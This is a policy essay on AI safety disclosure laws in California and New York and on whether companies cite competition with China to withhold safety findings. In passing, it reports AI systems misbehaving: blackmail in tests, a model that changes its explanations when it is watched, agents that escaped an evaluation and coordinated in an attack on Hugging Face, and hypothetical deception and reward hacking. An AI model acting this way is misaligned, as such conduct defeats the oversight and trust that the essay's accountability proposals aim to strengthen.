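When a government or company says that a disclosure would help China, outsiders usually can't check, because they would need to see the withheld information. Some critics suspect that governments and companies often cite competition with China to avoid disclosing information that would do little harm to security but would embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits.

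The charge that national security is used to avoid accountability does not apply to many arguments about China. A company that says a law will help China by slowing American engineers may be mistaken or self-interested, but it would make the same argument against a law that required no disclosure.

It is hard to prove that a developer is using national security to avoid accountability, because disclosures that would harm security are often embarrassing too. If a tester gets past the safeguards on a popular model, publishing the result would embarrass the developer and help attackers, so a developer that withholds it could have either motive. Cases where a disclosure would do only one of these are more informative. For example, the date on which a company first learned of an accident can be very embarrassing but is no use to China. Publishing a training method that beats every competitor's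 would make the company look good but also help Chinese developers. If a company hides the date and publishes the method, that suggests it is protecting its reputation rather than national security.

### What companies told legislators

Companies and trade groups have objected in letters to legislators and officials. When they mention China, they mostly do so to argue against regulation in general.

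In March 2025, the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. In OpenAI's submission, for example, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that China could benefit from state AI laws because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He wanted federal protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. In return, companies would voluntarily share information with federal agencies. Fortune (2025) remarked on the submission's "frequent invocations of China", which went well beyond safety. Lehane also warned that the United States could lose its lead if its companies could no longer train models on copyrighted work. Google's submission likewise asked the federal government to override state rules on frontier AI, according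 to TechTarget.

SB 1047 would have made developers publish a redacted safety protocol and hire outside auditors, so overriding laws like it would have reduced disclosure, whatever Lehane's motive was. He did not claim that a safety document would teach Chinese developers anything.

That August, while SB 53 was before California's legislature, Lehane put a similar argument to Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). He wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if their American competitors faced inconsistent standards. He asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. A company that chose the European code would still have had to publish some summaries, but one that chose CAISI might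 have published nothing, because agreeing to let the government test a model does not require a company to publish the results.

The opponents of New York's RAISE Act hardly mentioned security. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, a three-page letter on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, Hedger (2025) warned in one sentence that the bill could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI and so harm national security. He objected to disclosure for a different reason, arguing that forcing a company to describe how it reduces potential harms compels it to speak, which raises First Amendment concerns.

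Other industry groups did not mention China. CCIA (2025) complained that developers would be liable for what other people did with open models. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) said there were too few auditors to do the work the bill required. *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), which had nine signatories, raised concerns about start-ups and liability. If these groups had wanted to use China as an excuse to avoid disclosure, the letters were an obvious place to do it.

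New York's governor signed a version closer to California's law that December. In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), the business group Tech:NYC welcomed it as a step towards more consistent rules. CSIS notes that legislators had already removed the audits after fierce opposition. Large developers still had to publish their safety protocols.

Only one of these groups objected to publication itself on security grounds. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose 40 members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told California legislators that publishing detailed safety protocols under SB 53 could create "a roadmap for bad actors to exploit", but it didn't mention China.

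### What the Trump administration said

In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results with the federal government. According to Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Trump considered the requirement a threat to America's lead over China. Of all the official decisions, this one comes closest to using national security to avoid accountability, because it removed a duty to disclose. But developers had sent the results to the government, so China could have learned from them only through a leak. The objection was presumably that the duty slowed companies down. By May 2026 the administration was considering having agencies review new models before their public release. Loesel calls that plan arguably more intrusive than Biden's.

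In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order cites a "race with adversaries" as a reason for lighter regulation, but its objection to state disclosure laws relies on the First Amendment. It directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. It also directs the head of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. An administration that thought disclosure helped China would have had little reason to suggest a national disclosure standard.

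In September 2026 Trump attacked limits on AI in general but said nothing about publishing safety findings. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. The next day Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. A day later he posted that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman had written that same weekend that American competitive pressure could never justify recklessness, although OpenAI had made that kind of argument to the White House 18 months earlier.

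### Evidence against a blanket charge

Some companies have asked for duties that a company using China as an excuse would try to avoid. Anthropic supported SB 53, and its draft federal bill would require developers to publish transparency reports. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. The August proposals mostly concern safety practices rather than publication, so they are better evidence that OpenAI accepts regulation than that it accepts disclosure.

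Companies have also published findings that made them look bad, such as Anthropic's blackmail tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that misaligned outcomes in one test of computer use had fallen to 3.4%, from 18.8% with an earlier model. It also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model began to recognise when researchers were watching and changed its explanations to suit them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. OpenAI had a commercial reason to announce only the first result. These examples show that companies sometimes publish bad news, but not how often they withhold it.

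### The opposite suspicion

Leading companies also face the opposite accusation, that they exaggerate the dangers of AI, and of Chinese AI in particular, to get rules that hold back cheaper competitors. Many of those competitors release open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers without paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that American companies were calling for slower development at a "very suspicious" time, just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears that the leading companies could form a "safety cartel". But both think the companies' worries about safety are at least partly genuine.

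Lehane's submission to the White House gives some support to the suspicion that national security is used to avoid accountability. He called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and suggested that data centres in friendly countries should not use Chinese chips, or Chinese models that threaten privacy or security. These restrictions would have helped OpenAI sell its own models there. However, his concern about security had some basis, because CAISI later found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse than American ones.

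A publication duty would do little to hold back cheap competitors. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Lehane himself doubted that Chinese companies would obey state laws. Compulsory monitoring and security are more likely to keep newcomers out because they cost far more than writing a report. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's August proposals could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, though he thought such protections might be needed anyway. His company specialises in AI control systems, so it could gain from the same rules.

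Critics can attribute a company's opposition to a safety law to a wish to hide something, and its support to a wish to keep out competitors. OpenAI went from opposing SB 53 to supporting it in about a year, so it could be accused of both. The side a company takes is therefore very weak evidence of its motives, and critics need to examine the objection itself.

### Telling an objection from a pretext

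Someone who sincerely fears a disclosure can usually say which part of it is dangerous. Arnold's secrecy proposal, for example, singles out weights, new algorithms and new architectures. An objector who calls a whole category of documents dangerous gives outsiders much less to assess.

If a company releases papers or model weights that would help a Chinese developer more than the finding it is withholding, fear of China is probably not its main reason for withholding that finding.

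An objector who is worried only about hostile readers should be willing to show the finding to an auditor with a security clearance. A refusal suggests that the objector has another concern, which may be legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets, but is not the one they stated.

The best way to judge a company's security objection is to check whether the company still raises it when the results are flattering. If a company advertises an evaluation when its model does well but calls the same evaluation too sensitive to publish when the model does badly, security is not its reason for withholding the bad results. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because they don't see the unpublished results.

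The two disputes considered here are the Business Software Alliance's objection to publishing safety protocols under SB 53 and OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. In its letter opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) argued that AI's implications for national security and competitiveness require federal regulation.

| Test | Business Software Alliance on SB 53 | OpenAI on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it name the harmful detail? | Partly | No |
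| Did it publish equally useful capability work? | Some members did | Mostly not |
| Would it accept a vetted auditor? | No | Yes, if federal and voluntary |
| Did the objection disappear for flattering findings? | Unknown | Unknown |

The alliance called risk assessments and descriptions of safeguards the sensitive parts of a protocol, but gave no example of a passage an attacker could use. The law as passed lets developers remove such passages. Earlier that month, OpenAI, a member of the alliance, had released the weights of two models for anyone to download, including people in China. However, the alliance is a trade group for 40 companies and isn't responsible for what each of them does.

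The alliance's position on audits is harder to reconcile with a fear of bad actors. It opposed audits partly because auditors would see trade secrets, and it preferred that companies assess themselves. It even objected to auditors sending the state a high-level summary. Its better argument was that nobody had yet agreed on standards for auditing AI. The security point takes up two sentences of a six-page letter that is mostly about cost and vague definitions. Security was probably a real but minor worry for the alliance, which cared more about its other objections.

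Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving state officials responsibility for risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which federal agencies understand much better. But it identified nothing in the required documents that would help an enemy. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) names two supporters of the bill who were well placed to notice such a danger: Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense.

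OpenAI does better on the other tests. It had kept GPT-4's design secret since 2023, so it was not publishing its best capability research while withholding its safety documents. It also supported the federal institute that became CAISI, and agreed later that month to let it test new models. In this dispute, OpenAI used national security to argue about which government should regulate AI. That can still weaken accountability, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, but it is different from citing China to hide an embarrassing finding.

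### Who can check a genuine secret?

A sincere and correct security objection shows only that the public shouldn't read the research, not that nobody outside the company should. Yet the law often doesn't give any outsider access to it.

SB 53 shows how companies can use national security to avoid accountability. It lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to reduce opposition. Each company therefore decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish, and no outsider routinely compares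 the redacted text with the original. Illinois has since passed a law that requires outside evaluation, according to CSIS.

Legislators also removed a duty to publish risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Rivals could learn a lot from published assessments, but the public has no other way to judge these models.

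Legislators receive little detail about individual incidents. From 2027 the office will send them an annual report that anonymises and combines information about incidents. If three developers each reported that a model had deceived them, legislators might learn of three cases of deception but not which companies were involved or whether one of them had been responsible for similar incidents before. Officials may pass on individual reports, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Without such reports, legislators have to ask companies for the information. In 2024 a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI with questions about its safety testing and employment practices, and published the letter through Senator Schatz's office (2024). Such a letter puts political pressure on a company but doesn't legally oblige it to answer.

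Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap, but SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and legislators took contractors out of the bill. A protected employee who thinks a redaction is meant to avoid embarrassment can tell the state attorney general or a federal authority. The law doesn't protect employees who tell a newspaper, and doing so may be a crime if the information is classified.

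Employees can also invoke national security to criticize their own company. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he warned its board about Chinese espionage. He has said the warning was part of the reason, which OpenAI denies.

Injured people may never find out that there is anything to ask for. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public-records requests, and the law covers fewer incidents than its drafters intended. The version that the Business Software Alliance criticised in August 2025 counted a loss of control that damaged property. The final text counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, though an incident can still qualify under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might not lead to even a confidential report.

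Someone who knows enough to sue can ask a court to order the company to hand over documents, including the unredacted text. Judges routinely protect trade secrets by limiting who may read them. A government secret is much harder to obtain. Under the state secrets privilege, the US government can keep evidence out of a trial if disclosure would endanger national security, even in a lawsuit between private parties. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed a case against a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners abroad for torture, after the government intervened and claimed the privilege.

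The Supreme Court established the modern form of the state secrets privilege in 1953. In 1948, an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. They asked for the accident report, which the Air Force refused to show even to the trial judge. The Supreme Court ruled for the government without reading the report, and the widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them.

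In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found the report, which the Air Force had since declassified. It contained no details of the secret equipment, but it said that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields meant to prevent engine fires. The families went back to court, and in 2005 an appeals court refused to reopen the case, partly because the government might have been trying to protect information about the bomber itself. The equipment on board had been secret, but the widows had lost their best evidence of negligence without any judge checking whether the report revealed anything about that equipment.

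## How could a publication duty answer the security objections?

A publication mandate can protect real secrets without leaving every decision to the company that holds them. Legislators can limit the duty to certain kinds of finding, let companies remove passages, allow a delay, or reserve the full text for approved readers. Each option reduces what a rival learns but also withholds information from the public or other developers.

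### Covering risks but not methods

The capability-spillover objection is much weaker against a duty that covers risks and incidents but not methods. Fist, Khan and colleagues come close to this position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want companies to voluntarily publish far more about how AI progress happens and how much of their own research is now done by AI systems. They would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and the written principles that a company trains its models to follow.

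They think leading companies in both countries probably already know the industry's general technical measures, so publishing them would hardly change the balance. They make an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, splits the information in a similar way. A developer would publish a framework explaining how it reviews risks before using a model internally. It would confidentially send the Commerce Department summaries of the actual assessments, as well as incident reports within 72 hours.

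The cost is that safety methods spread only if companies choose to share them, even among American developers.

### What companies may remove

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act have almost the same redaction clause. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, repeats California's terms nearly word for word, including the duties to justify each redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require as identical.

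Trade secrets are the broadest of these grounds. Information generally counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Almost any good unpublished alignment method would qualify. If legislators extended either law to cover methods but left this clause unchanged, a company could remove the method and publish only a notice that it had done so.

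New York's law, like California's, does not assign anyone to check redactions against the original. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted protocol, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a text that also required a yearly independent audit, with a published summary. The amended act has neither provision, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the audit requirement was removed.

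California's abandoned audit might not have covered whether a company's redactions were justified. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the auditor would have judged whether the company had substantially followed its own safety protocol.

The five-year rule preserves evidence. If a state attorney general sued a developer for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, they would probably ask for the stored text first. But they would need some reason for suspicion before suing. New York's new AI office may also consider further reporting rules, including one that would make developers send it their frameworks, so it might be able to take on the checking itself without a new law.

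Under the European code, by contrast, companies give full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where systemic risk makes them necessary. They can leave sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards out of those summaries. Signatories must also keep technical documentation for at least 10 years and give the office the latest version on request, while public release is only recommended, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Compared with California, Europe therefore gives officials much better access to unpublished material but gives the public a weaker right to a document.

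### Letting approved readers see the rest

The independent evaluator in Anthropic's proposed federal framework would fill the American gap by reviewing each company's redactions. This needn't be very expensive. Suppose a company makes 200 redactions in a year, 20 of them to hide something embarrassing, and the evaluator checks a random tenth of the total. The chance of finding at least one of the improper ones is about

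1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

With only five improper redactions, the chance falls to about 41%. So spot checks would discourage routine abuse but could easily miss a company that hid one very bad result.

Approved readers also work under restrictions that make them less useful. In a post on the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a staff member at METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, described how the group prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what to redact. For months, only a handful of people at METR could discuss everything that went into the report.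 During a related exercise, one employee spent three weeks making sure his own manager couldn't guess how it was going.

Once METR could talk to more people, those people raised many points that had not come up before. METR would like more access, so its staff have a reason to stress the drawbacks of limited access. Still, if a few experts inside the group missed things that outsiders noticed quickly, a government office with a handful of cleared readers would probably miss things too. Such an office would also need a legal basis for secrecy, since the government can't ordinarily classify a company's own discovery.

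### Results now, methods later

Publishing a result without the method preserves most of the warning while revealing much less about how to reproduce the result. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, explain why even a result published this way needs two measurements, one of what the model can do before the developer adds safeguards and one of what it can do afterwards.

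Suppose a model gives useful help on 60% of test questions about making a pathogen when its safeguards are off, and on 1% when they are on. Readers who see only the 1% may think the model knows very little and underestimate the damage if someone steals the weights or finds a jailbreak, while those who see only the 60% may think the public product is far more dangerous than it is. Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely test both versions, and that the published results are often too vague to inform policy. They recommend requiring companies to disclose both figures to approved government bodies, and setting a minimum standard for what is disclosed to the public.

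However, a score alone is hard to check, because readers can't tell whether the developer chose a flattering formula unless they know how the scoring was done. A public summary should therefore include at least the number of trials, the scoring rule, and whether the safeguards were off during testing, none of which would help anyone train a model.

Methods could follow after a delay. The earlier invented example, in which a secret lasted about 10 months on average, gives an idea of how long is worth waiting. The cost of publishing after a delay is the secrecy that publication still cuts short:

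| Delay before publication | Average secrecy lost |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 months |
| 3 months | 7.7 months |
| 6 months | 5.7 months |
| 12 months | 3.2 months |
| 24 months | 1.0 month |

The first six months of delay keep a finding from a rival for about four and a half months. Extending the delay from one year to two adds only about two months, because the rival probably has the finding by then, while universities and smaller developers wait another 12 months for it. If leaks are slower than this, longer delays make more sense. A fixed maximum, such as a year, also means that nobody has to win an argument about danger before the method is published.

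### Sharing with allies and competitors

Governments could also share findings with friendly governments only. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes rules for what the British and American testing institutes should tell their partners in an international network that doesn't include China. An official would ask whether the information is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether it could advance capability or threaten national security if it leaked. If both answers are clearly no, the institute should share the information. If either answer is clearly yes, it generally shouldn't, and anything uncertain needs a separate decision.

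| Tier | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for testing and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, testing software | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Early safety research, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, results of pre-release tests once the model is on sale | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | The same test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, weights and algorithmic secrets | Don't share with the whole network, though perhaps with a particular ally |

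A model's launch is enough to move its pre-release test results from the most restricted tier to the middle one. Developers worry most about competitors learning of a model before launch, and that worry mostly disappears once anyone can buy access.

The proposal helps least with early safety research, the hardest part of the dispute, because that research falls into a middle category that the proposal leaves undecided. Thurnherr accepts that the categories need to be divided further. The institutes are also cautious partly because they depend on voluntary access to information. An institute with a legal right to that information could share more freely with its partners.

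Companies can also share findings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. This suits a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because each company needs to know at once and the public doesn't need the exact wording. But it doesn't replace publication, because the forum excludes academics, most smaller developers, and the Chinese companies whose agents could cause an accident abroad. And if the members all ignored the same problem, nobody else would be in a position to notice.

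Companies can sometimes test one another's models and publish what they find. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published results from its own misalignment tests of the other's public models. Readers learned how the models had behaved without either company having to reveal how it trained them.

### Would total openness leak much more?

The most radical answer is to publish nearly everything. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, released a plan called AI 2040, in which the United States and China agree to limit AI development and inspect each other's data centres. The plan compares three ways of handling research under such an agreement. (A fourth option is to stop large-scale AI research altogether, which would leave little to disclose.)

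| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | Researchers | Guess at share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all algorithms, code and experiments | Anyone can pay to run experiments on the same computers | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports that both governments have approved | Work inside a guarded site but can go home | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | Stay on the site and can't communicate with anyone outside | 14% |

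Model weights stay protected in all three. Under total transparency, a cap of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data would make the weights hard to smuggle out, and everything that left would go into a public database. The first figure is below 100% presumably because some progress comes from large datasets, parts of which would also stay secret.

The planners call these guesses very rough and say they aren't security experts. They also give no time period for the leaks, and a 47% leak in one month would be very different from one in five years. But the pattern is plausible. By their estimates, guarding the site and censoring its reports would still let through about 70% as much as publishing everything, because researchers remember what they learned when they go home. Secrecy works well only if a government is prepared to keep researchers from leaving, and few talented people would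 accept such a job.

They recommend total transparency because they fear bad regulation more than secret AI projects. If only company staff and a few officials can see the evidence, those officials have to rely on advice from the people they regulate. With open research, any scientist could point out a flaw in a company's argument that its system is safe. Openness would also make it harder for a company or government to train hidden loyalties into a model. Companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors would see each one immediately.

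This depends heavily on the agreement with China. The planners' main protection against leaks is that both governments would limit the development of new algorithms, so there would be fewer secrets to lose. Without such an agreement, an American law requiring total openness would give Chinese developers the algorithms with no limit on how fast they could build on them. The METR staff member likes the idea but concedes that the United States would give up much of its lead, and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. The leak figures also cover algorithmic progress in general, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a law covered only safety findings.

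### Five findings, five routes

An invented developer can show how these options fit together. Within one year its safety team makes five findings. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Finding | Likely spillover | Rival's gain | Public benefit | Suitable route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model deceives testers in 4% of long tasks | Very low | Low | High | Publish at release, with a description of the test |
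| A fix for reward hacking also cuts training time by a fifth | High | High | High if others adopt it | Publish the warning now and the method within a year |
| A prompt gets past the model's safeguards | None | Moderate until repaired | High for other developers | Tell affected developers at once and the public after the repair |
| A method reads signs of deception inside a model | Low to moderate | Moderate | High | Publish in full after a short review |
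| A test protocol measures help with biological weapons | Low | Moderate, and useful to terrorists too | High for the score, low for the questions | Publish the score and general design, and give the questions to vetted testers |

The reward-hacking fix is the hardest case. The company should first find out whether it can separate the change that stops the cheating from the one that saves time. If one change to the training prompts stops the cheating and a different change saves the time, it can publish the first and keep the second. If a single change does both, someone has to weigh the two effects against each other, and the company has an obvious interest in the outcome. Delaying publication by a few weeks wouldn't help much, but a delay of several months would at least let the company use its advantage in one generation of models.

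The interpretability method's middling ratings understate the case for publishing it in full. Its value depends on whether it detects deception, and a method that works on one company's model may fail on others. Outsiders can test it on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. If it fails, the developer needs to know before relying on it.

Publishing the biological protocol's questions would be dangerous and would also spoil the test. Vetted testers could still confirm that the questions are sensible, but the public would have to rely on their judgment. That is a real loss, though a smaller one than in the other four cases.

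If the company chose the route for each finding, it could always find a reason to pick the most private one. A law could make publication the default and give an outside body a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to approve an exception. The law would need to set up the vetted channel first, or reviewers would face the same problem as the bird flu board.

### The Hugging Face reports

OpenAI voluntarily used several of these options after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Its August report and the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research described in general terms how the agents got out of the evaluation, how they worked together and what they seemed to be trying to achieve, but did not provide the model or instructions for training one like it.

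Waiting about a month gave both companies time to close the holes the agents had used. The outside investigators could study material that ordinary readers couldn't, so the public did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account of its own failure. Other developers, including Chinese ones, learned that agents meant to be isolated may find one another, and could check their own test environments.

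This case favoured disclosure, though, because the attack had a victim outside OpenAI and the company could hardly have kept it quiet. Even so, OpenAI largely controlled what the investigators could see. If an agent sabotages an internal experiment, there is no outside victim, and the company may never mention it. A mandate would matter more for incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed, because those are the ones it gains most from hiding.

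### How companies could avoid the duty

A company can escape any duty defined by the word "safety" by calling the work something else. The reward-hacking fix above could easily come from a team called "training efficiency". Because that label would be partly true, it would be difficult to punish the company for using it.

Legislators could define the duty by how a company uses a finding. A company that relies on a method to argue that a model is safe would have to include the method in the published argument or in the version for vetted readers. Leaving it out would weaken the company's argument. The duty would cover the discoveries that a company's safety claims depend on, but not those it never mentions.

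A publication duty can also lead companies to do less research. Suppose a study costs $2 million and adds $3 million to the value of a company's product. The company will run it. But if publication would cost the company another $1.5 million, because competitors copy the result or newspapers write about it, the company would lose half a million dollars on the study and will drop it. Studies likely to produce bad news, such as tests of whether a model sabotages its developer, are especially at risk.

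Current laws leave room for developers to report less by assessing less. In California and New York, a developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its own framework, so a narrower framework means less to report. Developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, although its framework must describe how it handles that risk, and the law requires it to follow the framework. A fixed list of tests, set by someone other than the company, would remove much of the temptation to avoid assessing risks.

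Confidential reporting can also encourage candour. AI 2040 admits that total transparency might discourage research that makes a company look bad, because the company could no longer hide the results. Under a compromise that American aviation adopted in 1976, pilots report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. A similar system for AI could cover near misses, while companies would still have to publish serious incidents under their own names.

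Medicine has longer experience of a legal duty to publish results. Since 2007 American law has required the sponsors of many drug trials to register them near the start and post the results, normally within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked more than 4,000 trials in 2020 and found that about 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The government could have fined sponsors who missed the deadline more than $10,000 a day but had not fined any of them.

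That is a poor record, but the researchers could measure it only because the trials were on a public register. Nobody can do the same count for AI safety studies. A developer could register each major safety study before running it, giving only the question and the date by which it expects an answer. Even those details might show a rival what the company is worried about, so an auditor could keep the register confidential and publish the number of studies whose results were never reported.

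Penalties would have to be large enough to deter secrecy. Under the RAISE Act, a court can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the reward-hacking fix also cut the cost of a $500 million training run by a fifth, it would save $100 million. A company could then pay the maximum fine many times and still profit from keeping the method secret.
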